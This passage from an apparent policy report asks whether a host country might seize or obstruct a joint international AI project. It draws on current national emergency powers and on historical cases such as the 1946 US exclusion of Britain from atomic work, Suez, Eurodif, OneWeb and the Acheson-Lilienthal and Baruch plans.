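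A host that had promised money to a joint project could make the same demand, and the project might find it hard to refuse with its data centre half built. The partners would then own a smaller share of the project. But a host with a larger share would have less to gain from seizing the rest, so the partners might accept some dilution if it came with firm limits on the host's votes.

AI companies may be next. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026), the analyst Adam Thierer noted reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants the government to own half of each large AI company. Thierer rejects both full state ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing,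 which he calls "soft". He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that competition is better at discovering what works. He would address worries about AI through broad taxes or general regulation.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) would go much further than Sanders. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in private hands and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying. American law does not currently allow this, because the act does not let the government take ownership and the Fifth Amendment requires payment, but Congress could pass a law nationalising the companies with compensation.

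 Thierer's point about innovation should carry most weight with a host early on, when the project still depends on new ideas.

Congress is also considering bills that would let the government block dangerous models or place its own evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Ackerman says would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Rules like these could make AI safer and would not single out a joint project, but they would give the host a lawful reason to be in the laboratory.

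### China, France and Britain

China has concentrated on keeping technology and people in the country. Under border rules in force since 15 September 2026, it can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator says the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

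The government may have been restricting AI researchers before this. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) mentions reports that the government had kept senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, for fear that Western companies would hire them. The reports began with Bloomberg News, which named Alibaba and DeepSeek in May. These are press reports about particular firms, whereas the power to impose exit bans is now published law.

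China's influence also extends beyond its borders. In April 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore but with Chinese roots. A project in a neutral country, such as the Singapore facility that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, could therefore face pressure from another state whose citizens it employed. In October China also proposed export controls on AI technology. If such controls covered the weights of a joint project hosted in China, the government could forbid the partners to keep a backup abroad.

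European governments have strong emergency powers too. Since 2023 French law has let the government requisition people, goods and services when something threatens activities essential to the life of the nation. In principle that could include a data centre and the engineers who run it. France must normally pay fair compensation when it takes ownership. When it nationalised large industrial groups and banks in 1982, its Constitutional Council rejected the compensation it first offered as too low.

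In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that take property "with or without compensation". Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after thirty days unless ministers make new ones. The European Convention on Human Rights, which Britain has signed, would usually require some payment. Governments can also use old laws, as the Dutch government did in 2025 when it intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia under a law from 1952.

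So moving the project from America to Europe would not protect it from requisition, though it might change how likely the host was to use that power and how easily the partners could challenge it. An American, French or British court might rule against its own government, as Lin did. A Chinese court would be much less likely to do so in a dispute over national security.

### Pressure without a takeover

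A host can also put pressure on a project in many ways without using these emergency powers. For example, it can delay or refuse visas for foreign staff. In September 2025 American immigration officers raided a battery plant that the Korean companies Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia, and detained more than 300 South Koreans. Hyundai expected the raid to delay the plant's opening by at least two or three months. The officers were enforcing immigration law and may not have wanted anything from the companies, but the raid shows how quickly a host can halt a project that depends on foreign specialists. South Korea is one of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan.

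Security clearances give the host similar leverage over a project that does military work. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, and a joint project that lost its clearance might wait as long to regain it. Until then, its staff could not do classified work, even though the host had not seized the project.

Electricity is harder to do without. A data centre that needs several gigawatts must have permission to connect to the grid, and often separate permits for its own generators, cooling water and buildings. Different local and national bodies usually make these decisions, so a central government may not be able to stop a project just by asking, but it can slow one down. A 2025 Texas law also provides for cutting off large new electricity users in a grid emergency. That is sensible when power is short, but partners would have to trust the host's account of when there was an emergency.

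Some orders are secret. In 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain instead of building a way in. A joint project could not as easily leave the country where its computers were, and its director might be unable to tell the partners about a secret order.

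The host's own citizens are probably the easiest staff for it to pressure, because they have no other home country to return to. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. Other governments can summon an employee to testify, threaten prosecution or appeal to patriotism. The partners could respond by giving the most sensitive jobs, such as control of the weights, to foreigners. The host would find it harder to compel those employees, but could cancel their visas.

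## What happened when governments hosted or built things they shared with others?

Governments have several times taken, or closed off, something that another country had helped build or pay for. The case most like a joint AI project is the atomic bomb, which Britain and Canada helped the United States develop during the Second World War. In 1946 the United States cut both countries off, although its president had promised Britain in writing that the collaboration would continue.

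### How the United States shut its partners out of the atomic bomb

Britain was initially ahead in research on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and by July 1941 a government committee had concluded that the idea would work. The British gave the committee's reports to the Americans, whose own work was less urgent. That October President Roosevelt suggested coordinating the two countries' efforts or even running them jointly. Churchill took two months to answer, and the British had reservations about a full merger. Fakley (1983), a nuclear adviser at the British Ministry of Defence, writes in *The British Mission* that these reservations "make strange reading" with hindsight.

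Within a year the positions had reversed. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset", and that Britain should trade it for a place in a merged project while it still could. But the Americans had already decided that they could manage alone, and by early 1943 they were sharing almost nothing. The British considered building a bomb by themselves, but they estimated that it would take 20,000 workers and that the reactor alone might take five years, so they decided to ask again. They had lost their bargaining power, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but before they had even made a formal agreement, because what they brought was mostly knowledge and they had already handed it over.

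The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed that August, let the British back into the atomic bomb project. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. The large plants would be in the United States, since building them on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources in wartime. Because the Americans were bearing most of the cost, Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president thought fair. Scientists doing the same research would share it fully, but information about the design and running of large plants, which Britain would most need if it ever had to work alone, would be shared only under special arrangements.

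About 35 British scientists went to Berkeley and 19 to Los Alamos, where six of them led joint groups. According to Fakley, none worked in the groups that handled plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, often praised the British contribution but added that the United States could have got along without it. Canada housed a joint laboratory in Montreal that designed reactors, and scientists there also had only partial access. They could use data from American research reactors, but the Americans would tell them nothing about plutonium's chemistry or the plants that produced it.

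In September 1944 Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, and obtained a broader promise. They initialled a memorandum that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, this meant that the United States could not end the partnership without British consent. But Roosevelt told hardly any of his advisers, and after his death American officials could not find their copy, so the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The American copy turned up years later among Roosevelt's papers, apparently misfiled by someone who thought that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, had to do with naval guns or boiler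 tubes.

President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers made a third promise in November 1945, for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, written later by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes how that cooperation broke down. Britain had decided to build its own reactors and wanted American help with the designs. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to this help because it had given up its own work during the war. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, but much less readily where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

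The Americans had some reasonable worries. A plutonium reactor in Britain would be vulnerable in another war. A new agreement would have to go on the United Nations' public register, which might upset the talks on international control of atomic energy. Early in 1946 it emerged that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union, which made sharing secrets with Britain politically very difficult.

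Congress then settled the matter with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, also called the McMahon Act. It put all information about making bombs and producing their fuel into a new category of "restricted data". Passing such data to another country could bring a long prison sentence or, if the offender meant to injure the United States, death. The act also banned exchanges of information about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements later approved by Congress could override it. Roosevelt's wartime promises were neither, because he had made them in secret, and Congress did not know about them when it voted.

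According to *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023), British scientists lost access even to reports they had written themselves, and the last of them left the laboratory in April 1947. The United States took exclusive control over knowledge that its partners had helped to produce. It did not need to seize any buildings, because it already owned the plants.

Partners in an AI project could avoid one of Britain's mistakes by insisting on a public treaty that the host's legislature approves. The legislature could then no longer breach the agreement out of ignorance, but it could still do so deliberately. In American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, although the United States would still be in breach of its obligations to its partners.

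### What Britain had left

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new supplies equally, so ore piled up in Britain while the American plants ran short. In late 1947 the United States reopened talks, largely to get this ore. Under the resulting agreement of January 1948, it received most of the available ore, and Britain received information in nine areas. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, ending Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Arneson concedes that in practice the Americans shared less than the British would have liked.

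This precedent is discouraging for partners who hope to restrain a host by controlling its chip supply. Britain had real influence over the supply of a scarce input and regained only a small part of what it had lost. But Britain also relied on American loans and aid at the time, so it could hardly risk a long dispute. A group of rich chipmaking countries might do better.

Britain also kept its people and what they remembered. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos on the effects of the bomb, led the design of the British one. A small group of ministers decided to build it in January 1947, and Penney's team tested it in October 1952. Fakley believes that the British programme would have gone very differently without the wartime experience. But the British had gaps in their knowledge, notably in how to work plutonium metal, one of the subjects the Americans had kept to themselves.

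Congress loosened the rules slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the government pass some restricted data to other countries. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, eight months after Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. By then the Americans had much less to protect by keeping Britain out. Fakley writes that when the two sides compared notes, their weapons technology turned out to be remarkably similar.

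Britain had first-rate scientists and years of inside experience, but it still needed almost six years to build what the United States already had, and twelve to be let back in. Britain could tolerate this because the United States remained an ally and did not use its monopoly against it. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so a six-year delay might leave the partners in an AI project permanently behind.

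### Ships taken in wartime

Britain had itself been the host in 1914, when British shipyards had nearly finished two battleships for the Ottoman Empire, the *Reşadiye* and the *Sultan Osman I*. The Ottomans had finished paying for them, in part with donations collected in schools, cafés and markets. Relations seemed to be improving. According to *The Impact of the Confiscation of the Turkish Dreadnoughts*, the British admiral who headed the naval mission to the Ottomans ordered part of the Ottoman fleet out on 27 July to escort the new ships home. Two days later Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, ordered his officers to hold both ships, and on 31 July, when Britain was not yet at war with anyone, British soldiers seized them.

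Churchill wanted a larger margin over the German fleet and wanted to keep the ships from Germany and its possible allies. The second motive may have been the better one, because the *Reşadiye*, which the navy renamed HMS *Erin*, was the only British battleship at Jutland that did not fire its main guns. In the report's earlier formula, most of Britain's gain came from denying the ships to others.

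*Britain and Turkey*, a British defence of the decision, called it the usual practice of governments in such a crisis and said Britain had kept ships ordered by other countries too. The foreign secretary promised that Turkey's losses would receive "all due consideration". The Ottoman war minister at first responded well to a message from Churchill about compensation, according to a telegram from Mallet (1914), the British ambassador. History Ireland's *Seizure of the Sultan Osman and Reşadiye* is more critical of the offer, which was to repay the money in small weekly instalments. Britain paid nothing. The Ottomans joined the war on Germany's side that autumn, and in the *Treaty of Peace with Turkey* (1923) the new Turkish government gave up its claim to the money. A British minister told Parliament that both sides had renounced their claims over wartime requisitions (Hansard, 1923).

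The seizure also did Britain some harm. Within weeks the Ottomans had taken over two German cruisers, and they expected the purchase to calm public anger about the lost battleships, according to *Turkey's Bargain*, a newspaper report from that August on Papers Past. In October the German admiral who now commanded their navy shelled Russian ports, which brought the empire into the war. According to History Ireland, the seizure probably did more than any other event to poison Ottoman relations with Britain. It is harder to show that the seizure brought the Ottomans into the war, because their leaders were already negotiating an alliance with Germany and they stayed out of the fighting for another three months.

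Norway fared better three years later. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, when German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. In August, the US government requisitioned every large steel ship under construction in American yards, using an emergency law that promised just compensation. Norwegian owners had contracts for fifteen of these ships. Norway was neutral and losing about half its merchant fleet to the war.

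The two sides disagreed mainly about price. The American government offered roughly what the owners had spent, about $2.7 million. The owners wanted the value of their contracts, which had risen sharply because ships were in high demand. An arbitral tribunal in The Hague sided largely with Norway in 1922 and awarded nearly $12 million. The United States paid the following year but declared that it would not accept the award as a precedent. The award was more than four times the American offer, even though cargo ships are regularly bought and sold. A host and its partners would probably differ by far more over the value of an unreleased AI model.

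### Suez, Eurodif and the Russian launch site

Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal Company is probably the most famous seizure. The company was registered in Egypt but run from Paris, mostly for French shareholders, and the British government held 44% of its shares. Its right to operate the canal was due to expire in 1968. In July 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and a week later President Nasser announced in a speech that he would take over the canal and use its tolls to build the dam. The last British troops had left the canal zone only six weeks before. Egyptian officials occupied the company's offices during the speech, when Nasser gave the signal by saying the name of the canal's builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps.

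Egypt argued that it was nationalising an Egyptian company under Egyptian law, and it offered shareholders the previous day's closing price in Paris. Britain and France replied that the canal had an international character that Egypt could not change alone. They also expected the Egyptians to fail at running it. In September the company told its foreign pilots, who steered ships through the narrow channel, to stop work, and most of them left. Egypt recruited replacements from several countries, worked its own pilots hard and kept traffic moving.

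Israel, Britain and France attacked in the autumn, then withdrew under pressure from the United States and others. Egypt had blocked the canal with sunken ships, and it stayed closed until the following April. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay about $81 million in compensation, and the company kept its property abroad and became a successful investment firm. The shareholders did reasonably well, but the British and French governments, which had cared about controlling the route to the Gulf's oil, got nothing to replace that control.

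Eurodif, a company formed by several European countries to enrich uranium in France, shows how a host can shut out a partner without taking its shares. In the 1970s the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion towards the plant and bought an indirect 10% stake, which entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled its orders and stopped its payments. Eurodif claimed damages, and a French court froze the money owed to Iran. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused.

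The dispute lasted until 1991, when France finished repaying the loan, about $1.6 billion in total with interest. France had made the first large repayment in 1986, while groups linked to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon. Iran remained a shareholder but never received any enriched uranium. France could fairly say that Iran had broken the contract first, and it had good reason not to supply the Iranian government with nuclear fuel. But Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country must enrich uranium at home.

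Russia used its position as a launch provider in much the same way in 2022. OneWeb, a satellite internet company partly owned by the British government, had 36 satellites on a Russian rocket at Baikonur, a launch site Russia leases in Kazakhstan. In early March, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine and Britain imposed sanctions, the head of the Russian space agency said the launch would go ahead only if OneWeb guaranteed that the satellites would have no military use and Britain sold its shares. Britain refused. The agency took the rocket off the pad and kept the satellites, with no serious legal argument beyond the sanctions. OneWeb wrote off $229 million. It then bought launches from India and its competitor SpaceX, and by March 2023 it had enough satellites in orbit for worldwide coverage.

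When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a German X-ray telescope called eROSITA was in space on a Russian spacecraft, halfway through a planned survey of the whole sky. Two days later, the Germans put it in safe mode. In June the head of the Russian space agency announced that Russia would restart it without German help. Russia's own astronomers objected, partly because the instrument was German and partly because restarting it might damage it. The telescope was still off when he lost his post the next month. Russia controlled the spacecraft throughout, but this control was of little use without the people who understood the telescope.

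### Shared projects whose hosts left them alone

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, had its headquarters in Washington, and an American company called COMSAT managed it for its first fifteen years. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with about 60% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States could block any decision but could not make these ones alone.

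The United States then gave up much of this power on schedule, which is the best example of a powerful host keeping a promise that reduced its control. It had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and the new agreements of 1973 capped its share of the vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

The United States had little reason to break the Intelsat agreement, though. Members already had free access to all the technical data, and the armed forces had set up separate satellite systems. Intelsat's satellites were also useless without ground stations in other countries, which those countries had to build or let the Americans build. And the United States had wanted the project largely to impress developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so a seizure would have defeated the purpose. Forethought accepts that AGI would matter more militarily than Intelsat did.

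Urenco is harder to dismiss as a precedent, because the machines it uses to enrich uranium can also make material for bombs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it by treaty in 1970, and it has run plants in all three countries. In the late 1970s, objections from Dutch politicians delayed a contract to sell enriched uranium to Brazil, but no government has taken over the plant on its soil. Each country has a plant, so a government that seized its own would gain little extra enrichment capacity and would lose its share in the other two. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the Dutch and Germans had promised not to acquire them.

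In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer employed by a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's uranium enrichment. He later sold the technology to Iran, among others. Iran had failed to get enriched uranium from another shared European project, and it used the stolen designs to build its own centrifuges.

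CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has never had serious trouble with its two host countries, Switzerland and France. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Laboratories in other member states supplied many of its detectors, and their scientists run them, so a host that seized CERN could not operate the equipment well.

### Why some hosts seized and others did not

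Military value clearly matters, but it alone does not determine whether a host country seizes a shared project. Egypt seized the Suez Canal Company, a business, mainly for the tolls and for national pride. Urenco's plants have obvious military uses, but no host has seized them.

Urgency explains more of the cases. Britain took the battleships in the last days before a war, the United States took the Norwegian ships in the middle of one, and Russia stopped the OneWeb launch a week after starting one. At such times a government can say, and probably believe, that it has no time to negotiate. But the United States faced no emergency when it passed the McMahon Act in August 1946, almost a year after Japan's surrender. It wanted to keep its monopoly on atomic weapons.

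The explanation that best fits these cases is how much the host needed its partners. The United States needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat, and Russia needed German specialists for eROSITA. By 1946, the United States needed the British only for uranium ore. But hosts and partners can misjudge this need. Britain and France thought Egypt could not run the Suez Canal without its foreign pilots, and were proved wrong within weeks. Partners in an AI project could make the same mistake if they rely on a walkout by their staff to stop the host.

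Partners lose less in a seizure if they can keep a copy of the technology. A battleship can have only one owner at a time, so the Ottomans were left with nothing when they lost the ships. Britain's scientists, by contrast, left the atomic project with much of the knowledge in their heads. Partners with a full copy of a model's weights would be in a better position than Britain was, if they also had the computers to run it. But technology that is easy to copy is also easier to steal, as Khan's theft shows.

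A joint AI project would probably resemble Intelsat at first, but if it came close to AGI, it would probably resemble the atomic project of 1946. The same host might behave quite differently by then.

### Does compensation make up for the loss?

Compensation is often an adequate remedy for private owners whose property is seized. The canal company's shareholders and the Norwegian shipowners both received substantial sums. But the shipowners waited more than five years, and the award did not relieve Norway's shortage of ships during the war.

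These cases mostly support the claim that money cannot restore a lost strategic position, because governments usually wanted the shared asset itself. Iran got its loan back with interest but received no enriched uranium. Britain and France lost their hold over the Suez Canal regardless of what the shareholders received. Britain got no compensation for its exclusion from the atomic project, and it is hard to see what sum would have been enough, since it could not have bought atomic bombs from anyone.

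OneWeb is the exception. It recovered its position within about a year, without payment from Russia, because it could buy launches from other companies. The value of compensation to partners therefore depends on whether they could use it to buy a substitute. If several laboratories in different countries had models nearly as good as the joint project's, compensation might be worth a great deal. The limits on members' own training in MacAskill's plan would make compensation worth less.

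| Case | Trigger | Did the host still need the partners? | Compensation | Outcome for the partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic project, United States, 1946 | End of the war; fear of spies | Only for ore | None | British bomb in 1952; cooperation again in 1958 |
| Ottoman battleships, Britain, 1914 | Approaching war | No | None | Ships lost |
| Norwegian ships, United States, 1917 | Shipping shortage | No | About $12 million, after an award in 1922 | Owners paid, ships lost |
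| Suez Canal Company, Egypt, 1956 | Loss of funds for a dam | For pilots, briefly | About $81 million | Control of the canal lost |
| Eurodif, France, after 1979 | Revolution in Iran | No | Loan repaid by 1991 | No enriched uranium |
| OneWeb, Russia, 2022 | War and sanctions | No | None known | Service completed with other launchers |
| eROSITA, Russia, 2022 | War and sanctions | Yes, to run the telescope | None | Survey stopped halfway |
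| Intelsat, United States | No seizure | Yes, for ground stations | Not applicable | More votes from 1973 |
| Urenco, three hosts | No seizure | Yes, for access to the other plants | Not applicable | Shared control continues |
| CERN, two hosts | No seizure | Yes, for staff and equipment | Not applicable | Shared control continues |

This table can't show how often hosts seize shared projects, because a list of memorable cases will always contain too many seizures. Historians write books about Suez, while a shared laboratory that runs for forty years without incident attracts little attention. Thomas and Worrall's count of expropriated firms, which found seizures to be fairly rare, is a better guide to how often hosts seize assets in ordinary times.

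The record is also biased in the other direction, because governments seldom put their most valuable military technology into shared projects. The American armed forces kept their satellites out of Intelsat, and CERN's founders ruled out military work from the start. Many of the decades without incident therefore come from projects that were not worth seizing. The atomic bomb is the only case here in which a government shared something it thought might decide its future, and that partnership lasted three years.

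## How did the planners of international atomic control guard against seizure?

In early 1946, while Congress was preparing the law that would shut Britain out, the State Department was working on a plan to hand the bomb factories to an international authority. The factories would have been in several rival countries, so the planners had to consider what would happen if a host seized the ones on its soil. They concluded that nobody could stop it, so they tried to make sure that the host would gain little and everyone else would have time to respond. Governments never carried out the plan, so it shows how well-informed people reasoned about seizure but not how a host would have behaved.

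### The argument for a strategic balance

Five consultants wrote the plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They included David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. They reported to a committee that was led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and included General Groves.

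The consultants did not trust a promise to give up the bomb, and they doubted that inspectors could enforce one, because a plant that lawfully makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. Any government that opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose, so the consultants thought violations would be much easier to spot.

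But if the Authority owned the plants, a host could seize them. The consultants accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They wanted the Authority's charter to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. Any country that seized the plants on its soil would then face others with similar plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stockpiles small and, as far as possible, "denature" the material, or put it in a form that was hard to use in a bomb. The consultants estimated that, with these precautions, a country that seized the plants would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect a war.

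The seizure would be impossible to miss and would be "a clear signal of warlike intent". The other countries could use the year to take what the consultants called "counter-actions", alone or together. In the formula from earlier in the report, the balance mainly reduces d, the value of denying the technology to others, because the host's neighbours could also take it within the week.

The consultants wrote that a warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic war "if we take over the available facilities", so their plan was to respond to a seizure by seizing facilities too. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem with this in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). Countries without weapons can still race to rearm, and if a small head start would win the race, each has a reason to begin first. The 1946 plan is fairly safe if all countries start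 level, but less so if the host has prepared in secret. If building a bomb takes twelve months after a seizure, and the host has already done half the work, it would have its first bomb after six months, six months before anyone else.

### The years before the balance existed

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. The consultants admitted that other countries' only protection against them was America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. Building similar plants elsewhere would take years. If the plan broke down in the meantime, the United States would have given away some secrets but would still have the plants, leaving it "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

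Acheson's committee added that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or when the Authority began work. It would have to stop at some later stage, and the American government would decide when. The Authority's first job would be to survey and control uranium worldwide, so other countries would have to admit foreign geologists early. The Americans would hand over their knowledge in stages, with the bomb's design last. The committee calculated that the first disclosures might cut the time a well-equipped country needed to build a bomb from five years to four.

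For its first several years, the plan therefore offered no protection against the United States, the only country that had anything to seize. This made sense to Americans, who would not give up a real advantage in return for promises, but to the Soviet Union it must have looked like a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. The consultants recognised that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but they left the order to the negotiators because it did not affect whether the finished system would work.

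A joint AI project could have the same weakness. Under MacAskill's plan, members would stop training their own large models when they joined, but kill switches and any computers outside the United States would take time to build. If the project broke down before these safeguards were ready, the United States would again be in a favourable position.

### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech he gave in June 1946, Baruch kept international control of the dangerous plants and said that they and the stockpiles should be spread around the world. As well as relying on the balance this would create, he listed the seizure of a plant among five violations that should bring penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". No country could use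 its Security Council veto to protect itself from these penalties.

Baruch wanted speed because he was less confident about the warning time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might do it in only twelve months or, with secret preparation, "perhaps even in a much shorter time". He added that presumably nobody would start a war with a single bomb. He also thought the public had overestimated denaturing, a precaution meant to slow a host down.

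Spreading the plants also had a drawback that the consultants said less about. These figures suggest that an international plant would bring a host that had never had an atomic programme years closer to a bomb. Similarly, a country with no leading AI company of its own would gain more from seizing part of a joint project than the United States would, because it would start with less.

It is doubtful whether Baruch's penalties would have deterred the strongest hosts. Without the veto, the other powers could lawfully have voted to punish the United States or the Soviet Union, but enforcing a serious punishment might have meant a world war. Penalties would have been much more believable against a small or medium-sized host. The strategic balance had the advantage of not depending on a vote.

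### Why the United Nations could not agree

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect. Under this plan, inspection could come later. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said that international control made no sense until there was a ban to enforce. He called Baruch's Authority "a sort of international trust" that American companies would run as they pleased.

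Each side proposed the order of steps that suited it. The Soviet proposal required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building, and the American one required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. When others worried about cheating, Gromyko replied that the same objection applied to any treaty. It does, but cheating on most treaties does not leave the honest party defenceless.

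Soviet delegates also objected that the plan denied the sovereignty of states, that the Authority could paralyse a country's economic development, and that its inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of Soviet military targets. They expected to be outvoted, and had reason to. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 to 6, and under that plan the commission, where the Soviet Union was in the minority, would have declared when one stage had ended and the next could begin.

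The Soviet Union preferred national ownership, with periodic inspections and quotas for sharing uranium and fuel. A defender of the majority plan told the United Nations General Assembly that if nations owned the plants, any inspection system could be no stronger than the owners' good faith. But the American consultants had already conceded that an international plant also depended on its host's good faith, at least on the day of a seizure. International ownership would mainly have made a breach more obvious, because the host would have had to force out foreign managers.

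A strategic balance also requires deciding how many plants and how much fuel each country will have. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) has many entries on quotas, seizure and the location of plants, so the negotiators clearly spent time on these matters, but they did not settle them. About two years into the commission's work, a delegate told a UN committee that nobody had yet solved the location of plants or the distribution of quotas. According to the deputy American delegate, Osborn, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Canadians were anxious to discuss quotas, while the British Foreign Office suggested dropping international ownership in the hope of a Soviet concession.

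Each country's share of the capacity was hard to set, because an equal split between countries could still leave one alliance with most of it. If the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union each had one plant of the same size, the Soviet Union might face an alliance with four-fifths of the capacity in a war. If the Soviet Union had half the capacity instead, each of the others would have an eighth, and would be safe only if its allies stood by it. The founders of MacAskill's project are all American allies or partners, so they might not notice this problem until China asked to join.

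State Department planners pointed out that stopping production everywhere would be a simpler way to remove the danger of a host seizing working plants. But stockpiles would still have been at risk, and countries would have had to give up much of the atomic power they hoped for, at least for a time.

The *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) announced an impasse. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. In *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, Wu (1972) criticised the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. She also thought the early Cold War made success very unlikely. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the idea of a strategic balance, but it suggests that rivals may never agree on how to reach one.

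### From Eisenhower's fuel bank to Kazakhstan

By 1953 both superpowers were testing thermonuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower asked for much less than earlier plans had. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed to the General Assembly that governments give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. He said scientists would find ways to make this bank of material "essentially immune to surprise seizure", but he did not say how. The first contributions would be small and governments would keep their own plants and bombs, so a nuclear power would have gained little by seizing this material.

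The agency he proposed became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its 1956 statute requires it to protect the material it stores against "forcible seizure", and to spread that material so that no country or region has a large concentration of it. The second requirement applies the idea of strategic balance, but only to stockpiles. For decades the rule hardly mattered, because the IAEA became mainly an inspector and stored very little.

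The IAEA finally acquired a substantial fuel bank in 2019, at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal suppliers have cut them off for political reasons, so that countries have less need to build their own enrichment plants. Under a 2015 host agreement, the IAEA owns the uranium and a Kazakh company stores it.

Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the bank's uranium. It is already the world's largest uranium producer, and it has no enrichment plant. The stored uranium contains enough uranium-235 for roughly a hundred bombs, but at a concentration below 5%, and weapons normally need about 90%. Most of the bank's safety therefore comes from keeping the material where the host cannot easily misuse it. For an AI project, the nearest equivalent would be storing a backup of the weights in a country without the computers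 to run it. That would protect the backup reasonably well, but it would not prevent seizure by the country where the project runs its models.

### Enrichment plants with foreign partners

After Khan's sales of centrifuge technology came to light, the head of the IAEA asked a group of experts whether countries should run enrichment plants together. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), described how a host might break out by expelling the foreign staff, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continuing to run the plant without international control. The experts thought a multinational staff would make this harder, partly because the partners would be watching each other every day. But the staff cannot physically keep the host out, so their presence again protects the plant mostly by giving warning.

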